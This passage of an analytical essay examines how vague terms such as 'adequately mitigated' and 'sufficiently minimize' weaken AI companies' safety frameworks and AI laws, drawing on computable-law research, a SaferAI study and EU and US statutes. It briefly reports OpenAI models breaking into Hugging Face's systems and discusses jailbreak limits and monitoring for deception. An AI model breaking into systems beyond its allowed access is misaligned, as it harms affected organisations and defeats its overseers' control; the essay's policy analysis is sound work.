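Together these definitions make "not adequately mitigated" equivalent to "intolerable". If we replace "not adequately mitigated" with "intolerable" in paragraph II, it becomes the claim that a severe risk that has reached the threshold and is intolerable is intolerable. This is true of every model, whatever the threshold, so it rules nothing out.

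A set of formulas leaves a term undefined if two interpretations make every formula true and agree on everything except that term. Suppose one company sets T at one in a million and another sets it at one in a hundred. A model with a residual risk of one in 10,000 is then inadequately mitigated for the first company and adequately mitigated for the second. Both companies satisfy the definitions, so the formulas give no basis for choosing between them.

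Circular definitions can still be useful. "Debtor" and "creditor" define each other, but this causes no trouble because we can find out who owes money to whom. "Adequately mitigated" and "intolerable" likewise need at least one connection to something that isn't defined by either term.

Paragraph II helps somewhat to pin down T. It calls for thresholds to align with relevant international agreements and, more usefully, for companies to give specific examples of intolerable situations. If a company says that a one-in-1,000 risk would be intolerable, T can be no higher than that. But the company chooses the examples, and describing only extreme catastrophes hardly limits it. The commitments don't call for examples of risks the company would accept, which would show outsiders the lowest that T could be.

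### How programmers have encoded vague laws

Researchers in computable law, who turn legislation into programs, have dealt with undefined words for decades. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an early and influential project at Imperial College London that translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules of the form "A if B and C". Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help. The full Act came to about 500 rules, and the team ran about 150 of them.

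Their program works out whether someone is a citizen by replacing each defined term with the terms in its definition until it reaches questions a user can answer. Some of these are factual, such as where a person was born. Others contain phrases like "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The team's simplest solution was to have the program assume that such phrases always apply and give a qualified answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They handled one of the minister's discretionary powers similarly, by adding a condition that the rule applies only if the minister decides it should.

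These answers are informative because British citizenship depends mainly on dates, places and parents, and the vague phrases appear only at the lowest level of detail. For an AI safety commitment, the same method would produce "The company may release the model, if it has adequately mitigated the risk", which roughly repeats the original commitment.

Sergot and colleagues also found an omission unrelated to vagueness. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as a citizen unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents later turn up and neither qualifies, that conclusion no longer holds, but the researchers found no provision for withdrawing it. Paragraph IV has a similar gap. If a company judges that a model's residual risk is low, releases the model, and then discovers that its judgement was wrong, the paragraph contains no explicit duty to withdraw the model,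 although "deploy" might cover keeping it in service.

The European Union's AI Act includes a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises only after someone has failed in another duty. Providers of high-risk systems must comply with the Act's requirements, and a provider with reason to think that its system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) uses this duty as an example. The most studied logic of obligation can produce contradictions in such cases, but a later logic with conditional duties handled the paper's selected examples. Automated tools proved the conclusions that should follow and found counterexamples to those that should not.

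Article 5 of the Act prohibits certain manipulative systems that "materially" distort behaviour and cause "significant" harm. The published code has symbols for distorting behaviour and for harm, but not for either qualifier. "Significant" may be missing because the code seems to follow a 2021 draft that lacked the word, but "materially" was already in that draft. As encoded, the rule would prohibit a system that caused trivial harm by trying to distort someone's behaviour slightly. The proofs are therefore valid for a stricter law than the one the legislature passed.

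Another approach is to keep the vague word and give it several permitted meanings. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) encoded parts of the Italian criminal code. Under that code, the difference between snatch theft and robbery can depend on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body. The program assigns adherence a range of levels and works out a separate, consistent outcome for each. New evidence, such as a photograph showing a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist, can eliminate some levels. The researchers suggest that a judge can reasonably accept a conclusion that holds in every remaining outcome, while one that holds in only a few may need further analysis.

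This resembles how supervaluationists treat vague words. For the Seoul text, the program might allow residual-risk ceilings of one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per year, and report that a model with a risk of one in 50,000 passes only under the most lenient ceiling. This describes a borderline case accurately, and it may settle many decisions without anyone having to choose a single ceiling.

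But somebody still has to choose the range, and evidence narrows it less easily than in the Italian example. A photograph can show how a handbag was hanging, which is a fact about the handbag, but no measurement of a model could show that a risk of one in 100,000 is too much to impose on people. Even for adherence, the encoders sometimes had to assume the level. In a case about stolen earrings, they entered 4 because they assumed that earrings fastened to the earlobes adhere tightly.

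Some newer systems use a language model to supply the missing judgement. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a system for Dutch insolvency law, uses a symbolic solver for the structure of the rule and a language model to interpret its open-textured terms from retrieved court decisions. This depends on having relevant decisions to retrieve. Linna and Linna argue that better retrieval can't solve the problem for clauses about fairness or good faith, because reference material doesn't exist for every context. There are no court decisions on "adequately mitigated" as the Seoul commitments use it.

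Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose that a language model translate legal text into a formal language and a small separate program check the result. For a calculation such as a German filing deadline, the program could prove that the answer follows from the encoded rules. For an open-textured question, it would check only the structure of the argument. In their example from American constitutional law, an analysis must mark each of five factors as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a written reason. The program confirms that every factor is there, in the right order and without inconsistencies. Deciding whether an activity is "economic in nature", one of the factors, requires "a judgment that no formal system can supply".

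Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested the design against other legal AI systems, but structural checks of this kind would suit safety frameworks quite well. A checker could reject a release decision that omitted the residual-risk estimate, used a different threshold from the published one, or approved a model whose estimated risk was above the ceiling. These are real failures that a busy reader could miss. However, the checker would accept a complete and consistent report that described a useless filter as adequate. Heydari and Leowald expect fewer questions to need judgement as courts decide more cases, so this improvement again depends on courts.

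### Degrees of adequacy

Lawniczak suggests using fuzzy logic for the AI Act's vague phrases, such as "strictly necessary", though the experiments do not include it. In fuzzy logic, a membership function assigns the degrees of truth that degree theorists propose. For "adequately mitigated", the function might take a model's residual risk and return a degree of truth from 0 to 1.

Suppose a company's board treats a risk of one in a million per year as fully adequate and one in 10,000 as fully inadequate. If adequacy falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase in risk, a model with a risk of one in 100,000 gets a degree of adequacy of 0.5. If adequacy falls in a straight line with the risk itself, the same model gets about 0.91. Another board might consider one in 100,000 fully adequate and give the model a 1. Boards can agree on every fact about the model and still give it different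 degrees because they chose different end points or a different curve.

When a safeguard has several parts, whoever formalises the commitment must also choose how to combine their degrees of adequacy. Suppose the filter is adequate to degree 0.8, the monitoring to 0.7 and the protection against theft to 0.6. Fuzzy logic has several standard rules for "and". Taking the lowest value gives 0.6, and multiplying the three gives about 0.34. The rule from Łukasiewicz's system adds two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0, which gives 0.5 for the first two parts and 0.1 for all three. If the company requires a degree of at least 0.5 to release a model, it can release this one only under the first rule.

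The board therefore has to answer the original question of how much risk is adequate, for every level of risk, before it can choose the membership function. It could use a survey to fit the curve to the way people ordinarily use the word, but that wouldn't entitle the company to impose that much risk on them. Fuzzy logic does make disagreements easier to locate, because two boards can compare their curves and see whether they disagree about the end points, the shape or the cut-off.

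### What a proof of safety would take as given

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that words like "reasonable" and "material" resist formalisation by design, but also that safety-critical autonomous systems warrant computational guardrails. The two views are compatible if drafters separate the parts of a commitment that can be exact, such as the order of steps, the deadline for a decision and the duty to withdraw a model, from terms like "intolerable" that remain a matter of judgement.

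Even an ambitious proposal for formal methods in AI safety leaves people to decide which risks are acceptable. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to give quantitative guarantees that their systems are safe. Such a guarantee needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification under that model. They concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, and suggest that developers may need several specifications at once. They think the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, and that people should ideally set those criteria by collective deliberation.

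If this research succeeded, it could replace a company's estimate of R(m) with a proven upper bound, which would be much better than most current evidence. The bound would hold only as far as the model of the world was accurate, and the research would not supply a value for T. A proof that R(m) is less than T could be valid even if T were far higher than anyone outside the company would accept.

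## What studies of company safety frameworks found

The Seoul commitments do not set thresholds, and each company promised to set its own in a safety framework. Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, examined twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. None of the companies had stated its risk tolerance as a severity and a probability, and none had published a measurable limit that its deployment safeguards must meet.

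### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues first published the study in December 2025 and later revised it. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

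Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a benchmark that no AI company currently meets, and they say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

They also concede that the scoring is subjective. The line between "partially" and "moderately" is not sharp, and a framework that falls on the wrong side of it loses half its marks for that criterion. Several researchers reviewed and revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This shows colleagues can agree after discussion, but another team might score the same documents differently. AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on a broader range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

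The study also assesses only what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than that. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores do not show whether a promised process is any good, because a company can earn marks for a clear capability threshold even if it is set too high to catch a dangerous model.

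All this makes the totals and the ranking rather fragile. The findings about what the frameworks omit are much stronger, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability, and the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 company-criterion pairs.

### Severities without probabilities

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Meta earned most of its marks by listing catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gave figures for misuse: more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define "heightened" or "severe".

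These statements help define "severe", although they give it different meanings. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's figure but fall short of OpenAI's, which begins at "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries. A risk tolerance needs a probability as well as a severity. A company that says only that it wants to prevent an attack with a hundred deaths hasn't said whether it would release a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one, or only a model with a one-in-a-million chance. The companies also did not explain how they would set a tolerance, and almost all of them scored zero on seeking outside advice about it.

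Capability thresholds were a little more definite. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for instance, was a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. But eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful.

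No company scored above 10% on quantitative limits for deployment safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such a limit might require jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, to succeed less than 1% of the time. Meta aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them.

Commitments on protection against theft were less vague. Google DeepMind referred to security levels published by the research organisation RAND, and Amazon named the encryption standards it uses. The highest score for security measures was 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. The researchers suggest that security teams could borrow from cybersecurity, where others had already turned "secure" into a list of requirements. If so, commitments on misuse are vague partly because technical standards are missing, and these may be developed in time.

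### What two companies took out

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while the study was under way. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework described this speed-up as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and version 3.0 as "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Under the old wording, the company could hardly have denied that a doubling was substantial, although "substantially" was still imprecise because a factor of 1.8 might have counted too. The change also removed the dates from the baseline. Without fixed dates, the baseline can move forward each year and hide a large acceleration that arrives gradually. Suppose, with invented figures, that progress ran at a speed of 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.1 in 2026. Progress in 2026 is then 2.1 times as fast as in 2020–2024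 but only 1.4 times as fast as in 2025, and either period could be called "historical".

Other changes followed the same pattern. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, version 2.0 mentioned a "self-replicating CBRN agent", while version 3.0 refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". The new wording might be more exact if the scenarios are detailed, but only for readers who have access to them. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils with a role in governance, and version 3.0 replaces them with an "appropriate governance function".

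xAI's revision, between February and August 2025, changed verbs more than adjectives. The earlier version used "would" for its commitments and the later one uses "may". The company had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and now writes "we may notify". It also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

"May" has a clear meaning, which is that an action is permitted but not required. A company that says it "may" notify the police keeps its word whether or not it does so, however the other words in the sentence are defined. Critics who group such verbs with vague words like "adequate" and "severe" therefore make formalisation look harder than it is. A company willing to be bound can write "will" instead without needing a theory of vagueness.

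Neither revision proves that the company's practice got worse. A company might simplify its public text while tightening its internal rules, or discover that an old threshold was badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues object mainly to the lack of a published explanation, without which an outsider can't tell whether the company learned something or weakened its commitments. They contrast this with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which removed a promise to pause unilaterally but which Anthropic explained at length in public.

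### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is among the more detailed company frameworks, but it leaves its central qualifier open. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its announcement of this version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice.

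"Severe harm" has a rough size. A footnote puts it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For "sufficiently minimize", OpenAI describes a procedure:

1. Staff identify the plausible ways in which a deployment could lead to severe harm.
2. For each of these, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and "an efficacy threshold".
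3. They write a Safeguards Report, which gives the evidence on the safeguards, an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. It considers the model's capability, the threat, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create.
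5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board may reverse it.

The second step comes closest to a definition, but the framework doesn't publish any efficacy threshold. An appendix only suggests things to measure, such as how often expert attackers succeed with given resources and how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

The appendix also lists claims OpenAI could make to show its safeguards are sufficient. One is that monitors will stop malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm", and within "an acceptable time frame". Another is that a model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour like deception. These claims therefore explain "sufficient" using other vague qualifiers or a form of the same word.

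To minimise a risk is, strictly speaking, to make it as small as possible, which would be a demanding but recognisable standard. Adding "sufficiently" makes this a matter of degree, so a company can stop at some point above the minimum. The framework doesn't specify that point, so two members of the Safety Advisory Group could accept risks that differ by a factor of a hundred and both cite the framework in support.

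*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the section on misuse leaves it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This seems right, though the procedure does limit the company in other ways by requiring it to write down the threats it considered and the evidence for each safeguard. A group that approved a model with no evidence would plainly break the rules, but one that relied on weak evidence might not.

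### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI was still using version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 1 September 2026, when it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had introduced a second document to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

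The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000, its figure for deaths is at least forty times higher. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also says that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for three of its four risk categories, which is more than it promises in the Preparedness Framework.

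But the company doesn't disclose what it compares these estimates with. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds mitigations that "sufficiently minimize risk", and it doesn't give a number for either phrase. OpenAI also describes its cybersecurity tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the published description of the middle tier refers to "substantial" help for small organisations and to "reasonably hardened targets".

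One practice in the new document reduces the company's discretion. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This default lets the company decide borderline cases without working out where the boundary lies. However, it applies to capabilities, and OpenAI has not published a matching rule that safeguards count as insufficient when their adequacy is in doubt.

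In August 2026, after some of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also shows that the company can write exact rules. If monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The time limit is exact, although "conclusively" leaves some room for argument.

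OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of its Preparedness Framework by 18 November 2026. That day, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At each stage, it evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI has therefore changed what evidence it gathers and when it reviews it, but still has not stated how much risk it will accept.

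### What the framework lets people do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined what each person under version 2 of the framework could do without breaking it. They used affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible or difficult for particular people. In their vocabulary, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. For example, a speed bump requests that drivers slow down, and a locked gate refuses them entry.

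They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and requires evaluation of none. They also concluded that it encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous systems, especially if other developers do so.

The third conclusion is the best supported. OpenAI states that its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and can decide without its participation. The board's power to reverse a decision is a real check, but it applies only "where necessary", which the framework does not define.

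Coggins and colleagues' finding that the framework demands nothing depends more on their theory than on the framework's text. They argue that the document is materially no more than a PDF file, so people can always work around it. That would be equally true of a framework that set a 1% limit on successful jailbreaks. The claim that the framework encourages the deployment of systems with "Medium" capabilities also looks too strong. OpenAI deleted the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part in its work, and "allows" would be a more natural word than "encourages".

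The paper also shows how easily a careful reader can make a vague term more exact than it is. Its abstract says that OpenAI defines severe harm as more than 1,000 deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. OpenAI's own definition covers the death or grave injury of "thousands" of people, or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 1,200 people would count as severe under the abstract's version but probably not under OpenAI's. If an attack killed 50 people and gravely injured 5,000, it would meet OpenAI's definition but not the abstract's, unless it also did more than $100 billion in damage. Coggins and colleagues quote the full definition elsewhere in the paper, so they weren't trying to mislead anyone, but someone who read only the abstract would think OpenAI had set exact thresholds.

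### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several companies also have marginal-risk clauses, which make their own standards depend on how dangerous or how well protected their competitors' models are.

The reasoning has some merit. If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to make a particular weapon, a company that blocks the same explanation prevents few attacks, at some loss to its customers. Stelling and colleagues cite a related point from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with less stringent safeguards.

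The clauses work differently. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Read strictly, once one model on the market can enable that scenario, no later model can cross the threshold, however dangerous it is. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones. In the version of its policy that the study scored, Anthropic wrote that if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and that it might then lower its own requirements.

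OpenAI attaches more conditions. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements only if doing so doesn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but its minimum still depends on how careful the least careful company is. Suppose OpenAI's filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filter lets through 20%. OpenAI could relax its filter to let through 19% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and that condition depends on the word "meaningfully". The conditions also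 apply only when OpenAI formally adjusts the safeguards it requires. OpenAI already considers the risk from other companies' models when it makes its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient, and it does not attach the conditions to that judgement.

More generally, small increases in risk accumulate. If ten companies release models one after another, and each adds 5% to the risk that exists at the time, each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but the total risk ends up 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). This resembles the sorites paradox, except that different companies take the steps, so nobody is responsible for the total.

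A fixed baseline would prevent some of this drift. OpenAI chose a moving baseline for safeguards, but its High threshold for biology uses a fixed one. That threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by competitors can't change the comparison.

### Is the science too immature?

Companies could reply that nobody yet knows how to measure these things. Cohere left some risks out of its framework because it considered the studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". OpenAI warns that many of the techniques in its appendix "require further research". No company seems to have argued explicitly that fixed wording would mislead people, but the argument is easy to make. If a company promises a score on a test and the test turns out to measure the wrong thing, it can keep its promise and still release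 a dangerous model.

OpenAI's history gives this argument some support. The company used to check its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests with the safeguards switched on. In version 2 of its framework, it called this approach "flawed" and moved to a separate assessment of each safeguard. By OpenAI's account, then, an exact pass mark on the old test would have been a poor guide to safety.

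Stelling and colleagues offer a test of how far immaturity explains the low scores. They took the highest score that any company had achieved on each criterion and combined them. A company that adopted all of these existing practices would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. The result varies a good deal between the four parts of the study:

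| Part of the study | Median score | Score with peers' best practices | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Governance accounts for about two-fifths of the total gap, and risk analysis for less than a sixth. Companies could already copy each other's risk committees, audits and whistleblower protections. But the words "severe", "acceptable" and "sufficient" get most of their meaning from risk analysis, where even the best practices are weak. The highest score any company achieved was 10%, both for a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability and for a measurable limit on deployment safeguards, so there is almost nothing to copy. The researchers similarly suggest that companies have failed to adopt mature governance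 practices, whereas mature practices in risk analysis may not exist yet.

There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the 54%. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which then earned several of the top marks, including those for external audits and for its risk committee. A company with less capable models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because it is less likely to have to act on them. And a practice that suits one company might not suit another.

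The figure therefore refutes the claim that companies can't improve their frameworks, but not the narrower claim that nobody knows how to quantify "adequately mitigated". The narrower claim has other weaknesses, because OpenAI's procedure requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. Either the company has these thresholds and keeps them private, or it isn't following its own procedure. It may have good reasons for privacy that have nothing to do with immature science, since a published failure rate could help attackers decide which safeguards to target.

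Immaturity is also a better excuse for being unsure how large a risk is than for not saying how large a risk the company would accept. OpenAI already has to judge its probability estimates, however rough, against some tolerance, whether or not it publishes one. A published limit of, say, one in 100,000 per year would be hard to check and might suggest more accuracy than the tests can deliver. But it would let outsiders object that the limit was too high, which they cannot do while the only published limit is the word "acceptable".

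## How laws and regulatory codes use the same kind of word

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that cover the most capable AI models, but none of these laws settles what "acceptable" means by setting a number for how good a safeguard has to be. The laws do use numbers to define which companies they cover, how soon a company must report an accident and, in the three states, how much harm counts as catastrophic.

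### What the texts fix by number

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had earlier vetoed a 2024 bill that Goodwin's law-firm summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes as stricter. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which the Springfield Business Journal describes as modelled on similar bills in the other two states.

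AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figures and almost the same wording.

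Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in recruitment. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A Code of Practice explains one way to comply with Article 55, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with severe risks. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs call the Code "a voluntary tool".

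| Text | Fixed by number | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | No limit on risk; providers must set their own test thresholds | "Acceptable" residual risk; "appropriate" measures; risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 training operations | "Significant impact"; "reasonably foreseeable" effects; how far to "mitigate" |
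| EU Code of Practice | Framework ready two weeks before release; AI Office gets access within five business days; review at least every 12 months | "Acceptable" risk; "appropriate" mitigations; "state-of-the-art" framework |
| California SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries; $1 billion damage; 10^26 training operations; $500 million revenue; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; penalty up to $1 million | "Foreseeable and material" risk; "materially contribute"; "adequacy of mitigations" |
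| New York RAISE Act | California's figures for harm, compute and revenue; incident reports in 72 hours or 24 hours; penalty up to $1 million, then $3 million | California's terms, plus a framework "in detail" |
| Illinois SB 315 | New York's figures; yearly audit from 2028 | California's terms, plus "substantially complied" and "material deviations" |

None of the six texts sets a number for when safeguards are sufficient. The three state laws put a number on harm, but the European texts do not. The definition quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes a systemic risk as one with "a significant impact" on the Union market, without saying how many deaths would make an impact significant. Scope depends on training compute in every text except Article 9. The suspicion that legislators quantify harm and scope but not sufficiency is therefore right about the states and only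 partly right about Europe. The six texts are also not independent evidence, because New York and Illinois copied California and the Code elaborates Article 55.

A provision in SB 53 may help explain why laws use numbers to define their scope. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them, and aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Compute and revenue suit this purpose because an outsider with the records can add them up. The statute has no similar provision for reviewing what "adequacy" means.

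The numerical thresholds that determine which models a law covers are still choices. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk under European law but is not a frontier model under California law. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the European threshold as under review.

### Judgement inside the counted terms

The state laws' threshold of "more than 50 people" is exact, but the words around it are vague. They define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to deaths or serious injuries arising from a "single incident". Suppose attackers use a model to help them poison the water in two cities on the same night, and 30 people die in each. The 60 deaths exceed the threshold if the poisonings count as one incident, but not if they count as two. A court would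 also have to decide whether the model contributed materially if it supplied one step out of twenty, and the attackers would probably have worked out that step within a week without it.

The definition also sets a severity but no probability. It covers "material" risks without specifying whether a one-in-a-million chance of 50 deaths is material. Legislators have thus defined only the severity part of a risk tolerance, as companies had done in their own frameworks.

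The figure determines which risks a company must write about, not how much risk it may create. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model. A company could follow that process, conclude that its mitigations were inadequate and deploy the model anyway. It would break the law only if its framework ruled this out or if it misled people about what it had done.

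In two places, the state laws are clearer than the companies' documents. One is marginal risk. The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in "substantially similar" form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A competitor's dangerous model therefore doesn't excuse the next one, as it could under some company frameworks. (If someone posts the competitor's answers on an ordinary website, the exclusion might apply after all.)

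The other is "deploy", which the laws define as making a model available to a third party, other than one that is mainly developing or evaluating it. Internal use is therefore not deployment, but a framework must separately cover models that a company uses "extensively internally". Although the laws define which kind of use counts as deployment, they don't specify how much internal use is extensive.

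### "Judged to be acceptable"

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system must take measures such that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The wording doesn't specify who judges, but presumably the provider does so first, because it has the duty to manage risk. The test applies to the system's overall residual risk and to the "relevant" residual risk from each hazard. The Commission's original proposal had "any" instead of "relevant". "Any" is precise, but it would have required a judgement about every remaining risk, however trivial. Changing it to "relevant" made the duty more workable but gave providers another word to interpret.

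Article 9 comes closest to a number in its rules on testing, which require providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's purpose. A company that sells software for screening job applicants might decide that the software should wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified people. Because the company must set this figure before testing, it can't raise the limit to 4% after seeing the results. The legislature gets a measurable limit without having to know the right one for every product, and an authority can later ask whether 2% was appropriate. But the article does not connect these thresholds to its requirement that residual risk be acceptable, so a system could meet its 2% threshold and still have an unacceptable residual risk for some other reason.

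Some legal scholars try to interpret these terms using older principles. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects "acceptable residual risk" with precaution, proportionality and the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. These principles would give an interpreter better questions to ask, such as what a further safeguard would cost, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable would still depend on the meaning of "reasonably".

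Article 55 leaves out the qualifier and requires a provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). On a literal reading, a company that reduced a risk by 1% would have mitigated it. Deleting "adequately" from a commitment therefore removes the only sign that some amount of mitigation would be too little, without making the commitment more exact.

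The Code of Practice restores a standard. In the wording given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determining whether their models' risks are acceptable, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the full process has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model.
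2. It analyses each one.
3. It determines whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The company writes the criteria for the third step itself, which resembles the circular definitions in the Seoul commitments. But a signatory must also describe and justify its criteria, including its risk tiers, and give an unredacted copy to the European AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models. It must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that its existing models have reached. The justification gives the AI Office reasoning it can dispute, which a bare definition would not.

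The Code also ties "appropriate" to industry-wide practice. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under this standard, a competitor that invents a better safeguard raises the level expected of every other company, whereas marginal-risk clauses let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless. "State of the art" is also vague, but an expert can apply it by comparing companies' safeguards, without deciding how many deaths society should tolerate.

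### How OpenAI fills in the criteria

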